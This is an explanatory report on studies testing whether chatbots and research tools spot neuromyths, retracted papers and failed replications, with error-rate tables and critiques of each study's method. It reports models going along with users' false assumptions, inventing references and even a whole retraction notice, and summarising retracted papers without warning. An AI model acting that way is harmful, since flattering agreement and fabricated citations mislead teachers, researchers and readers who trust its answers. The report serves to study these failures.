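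They tested the free versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini available in early 2025. Two raters put each prompt to each model seven times, using a new chat every time. They counted a reply to a request as an error if it gave no hint that the assumption was wrong. They also tried adding an instruction to use scientific evidence, or one to correct unsupported assumptions. These were the error rates for the neuromyths:

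| Prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Is this statement true? | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| Request that assumes the myth | 65% | 66% | 51% |
| Same request, asking for scientific evidence | 56% | 64% | 36% |
| Same request, asking for unsupported assumptions to be corrected | 24% | 21% | 14% |

Teachers in earlier studies typically got 40% to 60% of such statements wrong, so the models did better than teachers when asked directly. The models' error rates at least roughly doubled when the same myth was built into a request. No teachers answered the requests, so it's unknown whether a human adviser would have objected more often.

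The last row suggests that missing knowledge explains only a small part of the problem. The models could identify most of the myths, but usually didn't mention them until told to look for bad assumptions. Richter and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. But the models would give the same replies if they treated the request as a practical task and answered only what the teacher asked. Asking for scientific evidence helped much less, perhaps because a model can add research-sounding support to a lesson plan without questioning the idea behind it.

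The error rates for requests probably overstate the harm. If a model suggests diagrams for "visual learners", the lesson may still be good, because diagrams can help everyone. The reply lacks a warning for the teacher, but it doesn't necessarily state that learning styles work. A reply that explains how to sort pupils into visual and auditory groups is worse, but the study counts both as the same error.

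Every request in Richter and colleagues' study contained a false assumption, because they turned even the 16 true statements about the brain into false ones when writing the requests. The study therefore can't show whether telling models to correct false assumptions also makes them object to true ones.

The same weakness appears in medicine. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes models that complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the information needed to challenge them. Models probably do the same with failed psychology findings. A request for a workshop on power posing has the same form as a request for a lesson on learning styles, and it gives the model less reason to object because the original power posing paper has not been retracted.

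### What a proper test would need

Nobody appears to have published a large test that covers hundreds of findings with known replication outcomes and counts how often language models present the failed ones as fact. Such a test could use the replication database maintained by the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT), an academic network. Each entry links an original study to its replications and records how they turned out.

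A tester could draw several hundred findings from it, some that failed to replicate and some that held up, and ask about each in two ways. A neutral question would be "Does holding an expansive pose change people's hormone levels?" A request that takes the finding for granted would be "Write a handout on using power poses to raise testosterone before an interview." Two error rates would then matter:

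false endorsement = failed findings presented as true without a warning / all failed findings tested

false dismissal = successful findings that the model rejects / all successful findings tested

A model that labelled every psychology finding as failed would score 0% on false endorsement and 100% on false dismissal. The difference in false endorsement rates between the neutral questions and the requests would measure how much the user's assumption affects the answers. The tester would need about 290 failed findings to estimate a false endorsement rate of around 25% to within 5 percentage points. Newly worded questions would reduce the risk that a model had memorised the answers. The date of each replication would show whether it could have been in an offline model's training data.

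The tester would have to check the recorded outcomes before using them as an answer key. For example, FORRT's entry for *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, a study of whether language models can work out what other people believe, lists one replication, by Ullman in 2023, with the outcome "failed". But Ullman changed the tasks slightly to see whether the models would still succeed, so his paper tests how far the original result extends more than whether it recurs under the same conditions. Both papers also cover only particular models, and a newer model might pass the altered tasks. The answer key for such an entry would need to specify which models failed and on which version of the task.

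## Do models know which papers were retracted when they rely on training alone?

Models relying on training alone mostly don't know which papers were retracted. In the most direct offline test so far, three models recognised as retracted 12% to 18% of a set of retracted papers that had all drawn heavy press and social media attention. In an earlier test, a model asked to judge the quality of such papers never mentioned a retraction. Mike Thelwall, a data scientist at the University of Sheffield, led both studies. The models he used date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

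### Rating retracted papers for quality

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, looked for papers whose problems were most likely to appear in a model's training data. They combined Retraction Watch's database with the papers that Scopus marks as retracted, and ranked the resulting 56,705 papers by how often news sites, Wikipedia and social media had mentioned them. From the top 250, they kept the 217 that had a usable abstract. About 70% of these had a retraction or withdrawal notice, and journals had retracted and republished another 12%. Most of the rest had a correction, a formal expression of concern from the journal, or criticism elsewhere.

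In September 2024 the team gave the title and abstract of each paper to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, without web search. They asked it to score the paper under the guidelines of the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research, whose top grade is 4* ("world leading"). Because the model's answers vary, they made each request 30 times and averaged the scores.

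None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or an error relevant to a retraction. The model gave 190 of the papers an average of about 2.5* or more, and 73% of the papers averaged between 3* and 4*. Reports on the 27 low-scoring papers usually criticised them as weak or unoriginal. For five of these papers, reports noted that the topic was controversial, but none gave the reason for the retraction.

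Timing explains very little of this, because only 8 of the 217 papers drew their first serious criticism after the model's training data ended on 1 October 2023. The team's search method matters a little more. They searched the reports for words such as "retract", "error" and "violation", but not "withdrawn" or "fabricated", and read in full only the reports on low-scoring papers. They could therefore have missed a report that called a paper withdrawn and still rated it highly, though few such reports are likely to exist.

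The result shows that the model didn't warn about retractions, but not whether it could have identified the retracted papers. Thelwall told Khedkar, in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, that the team didn't ask outright about retraction "because that's not what a user would do". For two further papers, the team had accidentally pasted in the retraction notice instead of the abstract, and these scored 1.01* and 1.13*. The model may have given low scores because it recognised that the papers had been retracted, or because a notice contains no research to score.

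### Asking whether the claims are true

Thelwall and colleagues then extracted 61 claims from the retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity". They left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical breaches. They asked GPT-4o-mini ten times whether each claim was true and sorted the 610 answers by hand:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---:|
| True or probably true | 43.8% |
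| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 13.0% |
| Controversial | 4.8% |
| Uncertain | 6.2% |
| Not true or not established | 14.6% |
| Not supported by research | 7.0% |
| False | 1.1% |

The model gave a favourable answer about two-thirds of the time. It called 12 claims true in all ten attempts and 38 true at least once. It also called five of those 38 unproven or untrue at least once, so two people asking the same question could get conflicting answers.

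The model affirmed at least one definitely false claim, about *Acinonyx kurteni*, supposedly the earliest known cheetah. The species was based on a single fossil that turned out to be a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012, more than a decade before the model's training data ended.

The model's answers cast doubt on five claims every time. Three were about COVID-19 (ivermectin, face masks and vaccination), and a fourth was about hearing aids and dementia. The training data may have covered these subjects far more than fossil cheetahs, or OpenAI may have trained the model to be careful with public health.

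Some of the claims may be true, so the two-thirds figure is not an error rate. One of the 61 claims is that pigeons respond faster than humans on tasks that require quick switching, and the test does not show whether that is wrong. The test also had no comparison group of claims from sound papers. If GPT-4o-mini affirms two-thirds of those as well, it is probably just judging what sounds plausible, but if it affirms 95% of them, it has picked up some doubt about the retracted claims even though it never mentions a retraction. Running that comparison would take little effort and make the original result much easier to interpret.

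### Asking outright about retraction

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, directly asked three open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, whether 161 papers from the earlier set had been retracted. All the papers had been retracted before October 2023, and the models' training data ran to at least mid-2024, so the models had a fair chance to learn of every retraction.

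OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the 161 papers as retracted (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%). Gemma has 27 billion weights and GPT OSS has 120 billion, yet Gemma identified only four fewer papers, so size made little difference here. All three models missed the same 125 papers (78%).

These figures count every "yes" as a success, even though the explanation was usually wrong. The models often named the wrong journal and almost always the wrong volume. Gemma attributed the retraction of a paper on near-ambient superconductivity to doubts about reproducibility and "data fabrication". According to the retraction notice, the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing, and there were also concerns about the reliability of its electrical resistance data. Gemma was right that the data were in question, but the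 notice contains no accusation of fraud.

The results also help to explain why GPT-4o-mini did not mention retractions when it rated the papers' quality. If it recognises retractions about as often as these three models do, it would have recognised roughly two dozen of the papers it rated as retracted, yet none of its 700 or so reports on those papers mentioned a retraction. Missing knowledge probably explains most of these omissions, but not all of them.

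### False claims about sound papers

As a control, Thelwall also asked the models about 34,070 papers that journals had not retracted. These came from eight journals published by MDPI, on subjects from the humanities to electronics. With only the title and abstract, the models made 28 false claims of retraction in 48,831 usable answers, or about 0.06%. With the full text, they made 55, or 0.11%.

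Some of the false claims were elaborately detailed. For one sound mathematics paper, a model made up a complete retraction notice from the wrong journal, saying the researchers had copied text, equations and figures. The prompt is partly responsible because it asked the model to copy out the retraction notice "if relevant". A model without web search has no notice to copy, so once it has said a paper was retracted, it will tend to invent one.

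The low rate of false claims is uncertain because many answers were missing or unusable. Almost half of the full-text queries (46,968) produced no answer or one in a format that Thelwall couldn't use. Testing three models on the titles and abstracts of 34,070 papers should have produced about 102,000 answers, but more than half of those seem to be missing too. If the lost answers differ from the rest, the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

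The control papers also make the test easy, because they are mostly ordinary papers with little press coverage, while the retracted ones are famous and often controversial. A fairer control would use famous, controversial papers that have not been retracted. Models may be much more likely to wrongly call those papers retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that 21 public chatbots wrongly flagged almost 18% of the sound papers by Joachim Boldt, a researcher with many retractions, but only about 4.5% of those by other people called J. Boldt.

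Thelwall checked whether real mistakes in the papers might explain the false claims of retraction. He asked the same three models whether the MDPI papers contained "clear errors" in their methods. Gemma's answer was yes for at least 97% of the papers in every journal, GPT OSS's for 58% to 95%, and DeepSeek's for 58% to 86%. He looked into 30 of the papers and found only two plausible complaints, neither of which he could confirm. If the errors the models reported had caused the false claims, the models would have labeled most of the sample retracted, so the claims must have some other source.

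### Does the prompt hide what the models know?

The prompt told the models to answer "from its title and abstract". In many of the wrong answers, the models took this literally and replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction. Thelwall suspects that in these cases the model only scanned the text for a label and didn't draw on what it had learned in training. The models usually found a label when there was one. The MDPI sample accidentally included three retracted papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", and when given the full text, the models answered correctly in eight of nine cases.

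The 12% to 18% range probably understates what the models know, because the retraction prompt didn't encourage them to guess. In his earlier paper *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?*, Thelwall gave models the title and abstract of papers from 2021 and asked for the journal, the year and the first author's affiliation. In pilot runs he asked ChatGPT to "report" these facts, and it often left fields blank or replied that the text didn't contain them. When he changed the word to "guess", it filled in the form.

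Better wording might not raise the figure very far, though. Even when Thelwall asked for guesses, Gemma 3 27B named the right journal for only 28% of the most cited papers of 2021, and GPT-4o-mini for 33%. For papers that nobody had cited, both got about 3%. The training data probably included many of the highly cited papers' titles alongside their journals, since each paper had hundreds of citations and a citation normally gives both, but the models still couldn't reliably name the journal from the title. Thelwall suggests that models learn loose associations with a paper's wording and don't store the paper as an item with facts attached, which would also make it hard for them to connect a retraction to the right paper.

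GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model from April 2025, named the journal for 57% of the highly cited papers. Bigger and newer models may therefore also recognise more retractions. Neither retraction study includes a leading 2026 model, so their percentages are not estimates for current systems.

A better test would ask the same question in several ways, such as telling the model to use everything it has learned, or giving it only the title so that it has no abstract to scan. The test would also need to ask about sound papers with the same wordings, because a model allowed to guess will wrongly say that more of them were retracted.

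### Why the models recognise the same papers

If the three models had said yes independently, each to a random selection of the 161 papers, the expected number on which all three said yes would be

161 × (29/161) × (25/161) × (19/161) ≈ 0.5

The actual number was 14. GPT OSS also recognised 22 of Gemma's 25 papers and 15 of DeepSeek's 19. Thelwall concludes that the answers reflect information from training and that the models' training data probably overlapped.

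That is the most likely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than the chance figure of 0.5 suggests, because that figure assumes every retraction is equally easy to recognise. Suppose instead that each model has a 90% chance of recognising each of 19 famous retractions and a 5% chance of recognising each of the other 142. Each model would then recognise about 24 papers, and all three would agree on about 14, even if their answers were otherwise unrelated. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem in multiple-choice tests, where nearly every model picks certain wrong options. It estimates the level of agreement to expect on a question from how other models answered it.

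So the agreement mainly shows that some retractions are much easier to recognise than others. Shared training text would explain why, even if the models were trained on different copies of it. A scandal that hundreds of websites covered will appear in almost any large training corpus, while a notice on a journal's own page may appear in one corpus or in none.

Other causes could add to the effect. An abstract that reports a miraculous result might lead any model to guess that the paper was retracted, even without knowledge of the case. Models also agree on topics unrelated to retractions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one large set of tests, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar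 size. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini make similar forecasting errors. It lists overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons.

The three models Thelwall tested come from different developers, which rules out one of these causes. A more direct check would be to count the web pages that discuss each retraction and see whether the 14 papers that all the models recognised have the most. Other kinds of experiment provide evidence on the larger question of how repetition in the training text affects what a model learns.

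### How far to trust a model that says "retracted"

False claims are rare in these tests, but retracted papers are rare too. Thelwall doesn't work out how often a model's claim of retraction would be right, but his figures allow a rough calculation. It needs one assumption, the share of papers that journals have retracted, set here at 0.2%. Take 100,000 papers:

- 200 of them are retracted, and a model with 15% recognition flags 30.
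- 99,800 are sound, and a model with a false-claim rate of 0.06% flags about 60.

Only 30 of the 90 flagged papers are really retracted, so the claim is right about one time in three. In general,

chance that the claim is right = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where r is the recognition rate, f the false-claim rate and p the share of papers retracted.

The answer depends heavily on p, the share of papers that have been retracted. The annual retraction rate passed 0.2% in 2022, according to *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025), but it was lower for most of the literature. In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that journals had retracted 0.12% of papers published in 2021 and 0.03% of those published between 1992 and 2021 (about 31,000 of 107 million). At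 those rates, the model's claim that a paper was retracted would be right 23% of the time for papers from 2021 and 7% for the whole period. The 15% recognition rate is for famous retractions. If it dropped to 5% for obscure ones, the model's claim would be right one time in seven instead of the original one in three.

However, people don't ask about papers at random. When a reader already suspects a paper and puts the chance of retraction at 10%, a "yes" from the model would be correct 97% of the time if the false-claim rate stayed at 0.06%. That rate would probably be higher, because models are most likely to wrongly flag suspicious papers. At a false-claim rate of 5%, a "yes" would be correct only 25% of the time.

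When a model says a paper was retracted, the claim is worth checking on the journal's page, which takes a minute. Even if only one in three such claims is correct, the claim makes retraction more than 150 times as likely as it was before. Thelwall writes that it seems safe to ignore models when they wrongly call a paper retracted, but a reader who sees the claim doesn't know whether it is wrong. The model's explanation for the retraction deserves much less trust, since it was usually wrong even when the paper had been retracted.

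A model's "no" when asked whether a paper was retracted is very weak evidence that it wasn't. If the model recognizes 15% of retracted papers, a "no" lowers the chance of retraction from 0.2% to 0.17% for a random paper, and from 10% to about 8.6% for a suspicious one.

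## Do deployed chatbots and research assistants rely on retracted papers?

Chatbots and research assistants rely on retracted papers, and many of their answers give no warning. In 2025, several teams asked these tools questions built around retracted papers and counted how often they named one without mentioning the retraction. The rate ranged from 1% to 86%, with the 1% coming from a chatbot that could find hardly any papers. Many of these tools could search the web or a database of articles, so unlike the models in Thelwall's offline test, they could have looked up a paper's status.

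### Questions about medical imaging

Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and his colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), five answers referred to retracted papers and three advised caution. If those three were all among the five, two of the 21 answers referred to a retracted paper without advising caution.

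For the other questions, ChatGPT cited papers that journals had not retracted. This doesn't show that it screened out retracted papers. Gu's team noted that it may not have identified them as retracted and may just have found other articles on the same subject.

In June 2025 the magazine's journalists asked four search tools questions based on the same 21 papers. Three of the tools, Elicit, Consensus and Ai2 ScholarQA, find and summarise research articles, while Perplexity is a general search engine that writes answers. Elicit referred to 5 of the retracted papers, Perplexity to 11, ScholarQA to 17 and Consensus to 18. None of the 51 references came with a note about the retraction.

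Most of the search tools did much worse than ChatGPT, probably because they are better at finding papers. A question based on a paper's findings closely matches its abstract, so a search engine that ranks articles by relevance will put the paper near the top even if the journal has withdrawn it. When the journalists tried Consensus again in August, after the company had added retraction data, it referred to only five of the papers. This suggests that it did worse in June because it lacked that data, rather than because it was unable to use it.

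### Questions about stem cells

Gu also worked on a larger study, *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 on 93 retracted research papers about stem cells. The researchers found the papers in PubMed, an index of medical literature, and turned each one's conclusion into a question of the form "Which study concludes that ...?" They don't say whether web search was on, but ChatGPT gave links in some of its answers, which suggests that it was searching at least part of the time.

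A correct answer to such a question gives the retracted paper and warns the reader about it. Yao and colleagues expected a good model to find most of the papers, and ChatGPT largely succeeded, basing 74 of its 93 answers on retracted papers. In 47 of those 74 answers (46 in the results table), it also mentioned the retraction, gave the reason and advised caution. It failed in the other 27 or so, where it presented the paper as ordinary research.

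For Grok 3 the article gives two figures, 53 answers in the text and 69 in the results table. The lower figure must be wrong, because ChatGPT and Grok 3 had 59 retracted papers in common. The higher one also fits the total that Chauhan cites, 84 of the 93 papers used by at least one of the chatbots:

74 (ChatGPT) + 69 (Grok 3) − 59 (both) = 84

DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, which ChatGPT had also used, so it adds nothing to the total. Grok 3 mentioned the retraction in 32 of its 69 answers.

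Even 32 may overstate the warnings an ordinary user would see. Yao and colleagues noticed that Grok 3's answers grew more detailed and included more comments on retractions as a session went on, and that this pattern started again after each pause. Earlier questions in a chat may have primed it to mention retractions, in which case someone who asks a single question would get fewer warnings.

DeepSeek scored one because it failed to identify the papers, not because it was cautious. It made up a reference in 82 of its 93 answers. In eight others it described the findings without naming a study, and in two it cited a paper that had not been retracted. Yao and colleagues also asked about 20 sound papers from the same journals and years as some of the retracted ones. DeepSeek made up references for all 20, while Grok 3 gave the right title for 16.

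DeepSeek can pass on a retracted claim even when it invents the reference. Its answers typically confirmed that a study on the topic existed, summarised the findings, and then explained the biology behind them. Some of the invented titles were so close to the real ones that searching for them brought up the retracted paper. DeepSeek's users were often reading support for a withdrawn finding with no real paper to check, even though it looks the safest of the three chatbots by citation count.

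None of the three chatbots called any of the 20 sound papers retracted. But with so few papers, this result is still consistent with a chatbot wrongly calling as many as 16% of sound papers retracted.

### Nine tools and five tasks

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate someone exploring a new topic rather than someone asking for one particular study, which is an unusual request. They used free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025 and did not report whether web search was on. They tested the tools on 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025.

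For each paper they gave every tool five tasks:

1. Give an overview of publications on the paper's keywords.
2. List relevant articles on the same keywords.
3. Summarise the paper, given its title and authors.
4. Say whether the paper is retracted.
5. Explain why it is retracted.

They asked everything twice and marked each answer right or wrong. An answer that called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. In the first two tasks, an answer also counted as wrong if it included the retracted paper without a warning.

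| Tool | All five tasks right (of 15 papers) | Unflagged in overview or list (of 15) | Marks that changed on repeat (of 75) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

Getting all five tasks right is hard. A tool with an independent 88% chance of success on each task would get all five right for about 53% of papers, which is ChatGPT 5's score. The ranking of the general chatbots is also very uncertain because the sample has only 15 papers. The 95% confidence interval is 30% to 75% for ChatGPT 5 and 11% to 52% for Copilot.

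The gap between general and specialist tools is too large to be due to chance. The six general tools got 36 of 90 complete sets right, while the three specialist research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, got none of 45. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of the specialist tools rely on fixed databases that their makers don't regularly update from sources such as PubMed.

That may be true, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. ScienceOS and Consensus included an unflagged retracted paper in the overview or list for six of the 15 papers, the same number as Claude, which got seven complete sets right. The rest of the gap must come from the summaries and the direct questions. A tool built to search for articles may have no good way to answer questions about what happened to one, and a single task it can't answer would bring its score to zero. OpenEvidence, a medical tool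 that Labenbacher and colleagues analysed separately, showed a similar split, with good overviews but poor results at identifying retracted papers.

The overview scores also have a weakness, because a tool passes if it never finds the retracted paper. Labenbacher and colleagues later added a control group of non-retracted papers, which the tools found from their keywords in up to 90% of cases. But they tested newer versions of the tools, so the result can't show how many of the original passes came from caution rather than from failing to find the paper.

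The 15 papers include Wakefield's MMR article and the original PREDIMED report. As with Chauhan's score, mentioning either one without flagging its retraction counts equally against a tool.

### Checking a list of references

Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas in Brazil and his colleagues tested a more direct use by giving a chatbot a list of 132 publications and asking which had been retracted. According to Retraction Watch, 50 were the most cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who tops the site's leaderboard of retractions. Another 50 were his most cited unretracted papers, and the remaining 32 were by other people called J. Boldt.

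On average, the 21 chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They made false claims about Boldt's sound papers at a higher rate (almost 18%) than about his namesakes' papers (about 4.5%), which suggests that they relied partly on his reputation. His reputation is a reasonable basis for suspicion, but it doesn't show which of his papers were retracted.

Suppose a chatbot with those false-claim rates flags 25 of the 50 retracted papers, slightly more than average. It would also flag about nine of Boldt's sound papers and one or two by the others. About 70% of the flagged papers would then be retracted, compared with 38% of the whole list. But an author who deleted every flagged paper would still have 25 retracted ones, about a quarter of the remaining references.

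Metze and colleagues ran the first test in April 2025 and retested seven of the chatbots in July, using the original prompt and a shorter one. This time some replies hedged, calling a paper "worth double-checking" or "likely one of the retracted ones". Metze considers these hedges useless in practice. That seems too harsh if the chatbots hedge mainly about retracted papers, because checking a paper is quick. His stronger complaint is that the same prompt can produce a different list the next day.

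Serge Horbach, who studies the sociology of science at Radboud University, told Retraction Watch that he read the study as a warning not to use chatbots this way. Thelwall replied that a conscientious author might use them this way to avoid looking up every reference by hand.

### Which results are comparable

Comparisons are most reliable between tools that answered the same questions about the same papers, such as the four search tools in the magazine's test or the nine in Labenbacher and colleagues' trial. Comparisons between audits are much less reliable. ChatGPT named a retracted paper without a warning for about 10% of the imaging papers, 29% of the stem-cell papers and 20% of the papers in the nine-tool trial. But ChatGPT was asked for one particular study in the stem-cell audit and was given only keywords in the trial, so the difference is weak evidence that it handles one field better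 than another.

Labenbacher and colleagues misreport Gu's imaging study, writing that ChatGPT referred to retracted papers, without acknowledging their status, in more than 70% of prompts. ChatGPT made five such references in 21 questions (24%), and some of those answers advised caution. The 70% figure would be closer to the share of stem-cell answers that used a retracted paper, but many of those also included warnings.

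Nobody appears to have published an audit of this kind on models released in 2026. The newest model in these tests is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the percentages may be well out of date. *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026) shows, with two examples from October 2026, that the problem persists.

When asked whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, ChatGPT called one study "the most directly relevant" and described it as peer-reviewed, but didn't mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. Brian Wansink, a former Cornell food researcher known for a long series of retractions, wrote the study. When asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a protein on immune cells, regulates the immune response, ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation" to use, although the journal had retracted it in July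 2024 for falsified data.

McIntosh and Agrawal don't give the model version, the search setting or the number of questions they tried, so their examples can't show how often the error occurs. The examples do show that asking for trustworthy research is not enough to prevent it. The soy retraction was more than nine years old, so training data that ended before the retraction is unlikely to explain the error.

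### How a tool with web search misses a retraction

A search-enabled tool can warn of a retraction only if the search returns evidence of it and the model mentions that evidence. Both steps fail in practice.

A tool's search may return an unmarked copy of a retracted paper. Librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, looked for a 2021 paper on tamoxifen and brain tumours shortly after its retraction in May 2025. The publisher's site and PubMed both clearly marked it as retracted. However, MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* reports that SciSpace returned what seemed to be the original PDF, without a retraction stamp. When the librarians asked SciSpace's chat function whether the paper had been retracted, it replied that the paper didn't discuss this. The original article was published before the retraction, so a tool that reads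 only that article can't detect it. SciSpace also failed to find the separate retraction notice, though it was in the same journal.

Consensus gave no warning either. Its link led to the publisher's page, which had a red banner, but only users who clicked through would have seen it.

Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, told MIT Technology Review that most academic search engines don't check retraction data in real time, so users depend on the accuracy of the stored data. Even real-time checks would not catch everything. Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, avoids calling its database comprehensive, because people have to compile it by hand. Publishers also label problem papers inconsistently, with terms such as "correction", "erratum" and "expression of concern" as well as "retracted".

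A tool that doesn't check whether papers have been retracted may still flag a famous retraction because other pages mention it. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, compared a widely discussed retracted paper on academic mentoring with a 2020 paper that its journal had quietly retracted. Almost nobody had written about the 2020 paper's retraction, apart from one Retraction Watch post and a brief online comment. Ai2 ScholarQA mentioned the mentoring paper's retraction but summarised the 2020 paper without a warning. Tay thinks the tool relied on remarks in articles that cited the mentoring paper, and no articles had commented on the 2020 paper.

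Another research assistant, Undermind, instead missed the famous retraction. It caught the obscure one because its stored record for that paper had "RETRACTED" in the title. The Deep Research modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which run long searches of the open web, found the Retraction Watch post and reported the retraction.

Two papers are too few to establish how well any of these products works. But Tay's comparison suggests that tests on famous retractions, such as the ten most cited ones used in the nine-tool trial, overstate how well some tools handle ordinary retracted papers.

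A tool can label a paper as retracted and still leave that out of its answer. The research assistant scite marked the mentoring paper as retracted in its search results, yet its written answer summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction. Tay saw the same problem with uploaded files. He gave OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page, and both summarised it without a warning. They also gave no warning with an unstamped copy, although o3 could have searched the web.

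An experiment on corrected laws suggests that a failure to understand labels is not the models' main obstacle. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) tested five models on 59 passages of European Union law that had contained an error, showing them the original and corrected wording side by side. When asked which version applied, the models chose the corrected one 53% of the time, close to chance. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When Gracia labelled each passage as the original or the correction and added its date, those four chose correctly in 99% to 100% of cases and the smallest model in 65%.

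The labelled test was easy because the prompt said that one version was a correction and asked which version to trust, whereas Tay had asked only for a summary. This fits his finding that the stamp often had no effect unless the user explicitly asked whether the paper was retracted. Yao and colleagues propose training models to recognise the marks that journals put on retracted articles. That would help when a model can't read a mark, but the models in Tay's tests also needed to mention the mark without being asked.

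## Can models tell findings that replicate from findings that do not?

Language models can tell findings that replicate from findings that don't, but only modestly well when they haven't read about the replication. The ability would be useful because nobody has tried to replicate most published findings, so a model usually has no refutation to learn from. Researchers have tested models on three related tasks: judging whether a stated hypothesis is true, forecasting the result of a study, and answering as a simulated participant. Models do best at forecasting. In all three tasks, they tend to overestimate effects or expect effects that don't exist.

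### Remembering an outcome and predicting one

If a model classifies ego depletion as a finding that failed to replicate, it may be recalling the multi-site projects of 2016 and 2021 from its training data. To predict the failure, it would have to infer it from the claim and the design of the original experiment. Tests on famous replications can't distinguish recall from prediction, so the safest tests use results that came out after the model's training data ended.

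Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used only results of this kind. She also turned off web search and asked the models to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the 39 papers she kept, but they did flag some in papers she had excluded because the findings were already public, which shows that they recognised at least some leaked results.

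In a test described in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reported recalling 14 of 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it gave for them was within 0.20 of the original d. However, a model that can't recall the exact d can still recall whether the finding replicated, which is enough to invalidate a test of prediction.

Statistical checks for memorisation can miss this too. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) compared how well a model predicted each test item with how much ordinary software could compress it. The Gettysburg Address showed signs of memorisation and the test items didn't. However, in models with known training data, items from the training set scored much like items from outside it. The check can catch text that appears many times in the training data, but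 it could easily miss a replication report that appears once. The models also did no better on items published early in 2023 than on later ones, which is better evidence against memorisation.

### Judging a stated hypothesis

*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT on 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management articles published since 2021. ChatGPT was asked ten times whether each hypothesis was true, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the article's result. Accuracy was 76.5% with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and 80% with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. For hypotheses that the articles did not support, accuracy was 13.6% and 16.4%, respectively.

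Cicek and colleagues adjusted the 2025 score for guessing:

adjusted accuracy = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

This assumes that a guesser would be right half the time, but the articles supported most of their hypotheses. For GPT-5 mini to score 80% overall, at least 76% of the 719 hypotheses must have been supported, even if it got every supported one right. A program that always answered "true" would therefore score at least 76%, and it would beat GPT-5 mini if the model got fewer than about 96% of the supported hypotheses right. Cicek and colleagues call their adjusted figure Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. But kappa normally accounts for the mix of true and false answers, and calculated that way it would be at most about 0.23.

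In 2025, ChatGPT judged 73% of the hypotheses correctly in all ten attempts and another 13.9% incorrectly in all ten, so its answers were identical for about 87%. *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts* (Petrova, 2026) mistakenly reported that they were identical for only 73%. The hypotheses it got wrong every time account for roughly 70% of all its wrong answers. Cicek and colleagues advise managers to repeat a question to expose unreliable answers, but repetition would not have exposed most of these errors.

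A hypothesis that its own article failed to support is also different from a finding that failed to replicate. ChatGPT would get a point for calling a hypothesis true if the article reported a positive result, even if that result later failed to replicate. In the study, ChatGPT did strongly tend to agree with claims that sound like published research, and this tendency would lead a model to endorse a failed finding whenever it didn't know about the refutation. Neither version of ChatGPT was a leading model of 2026, and those models might do better.

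### Forecasting new results

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast 24 effects from a large study of anger at work. In that study, 7,665 people from 23 countries rated six traits, including competence and warmth, of a man or woman who reacted to an incident with or without anger. The results were unpublished at the time, so they could not have been in the models' training data.

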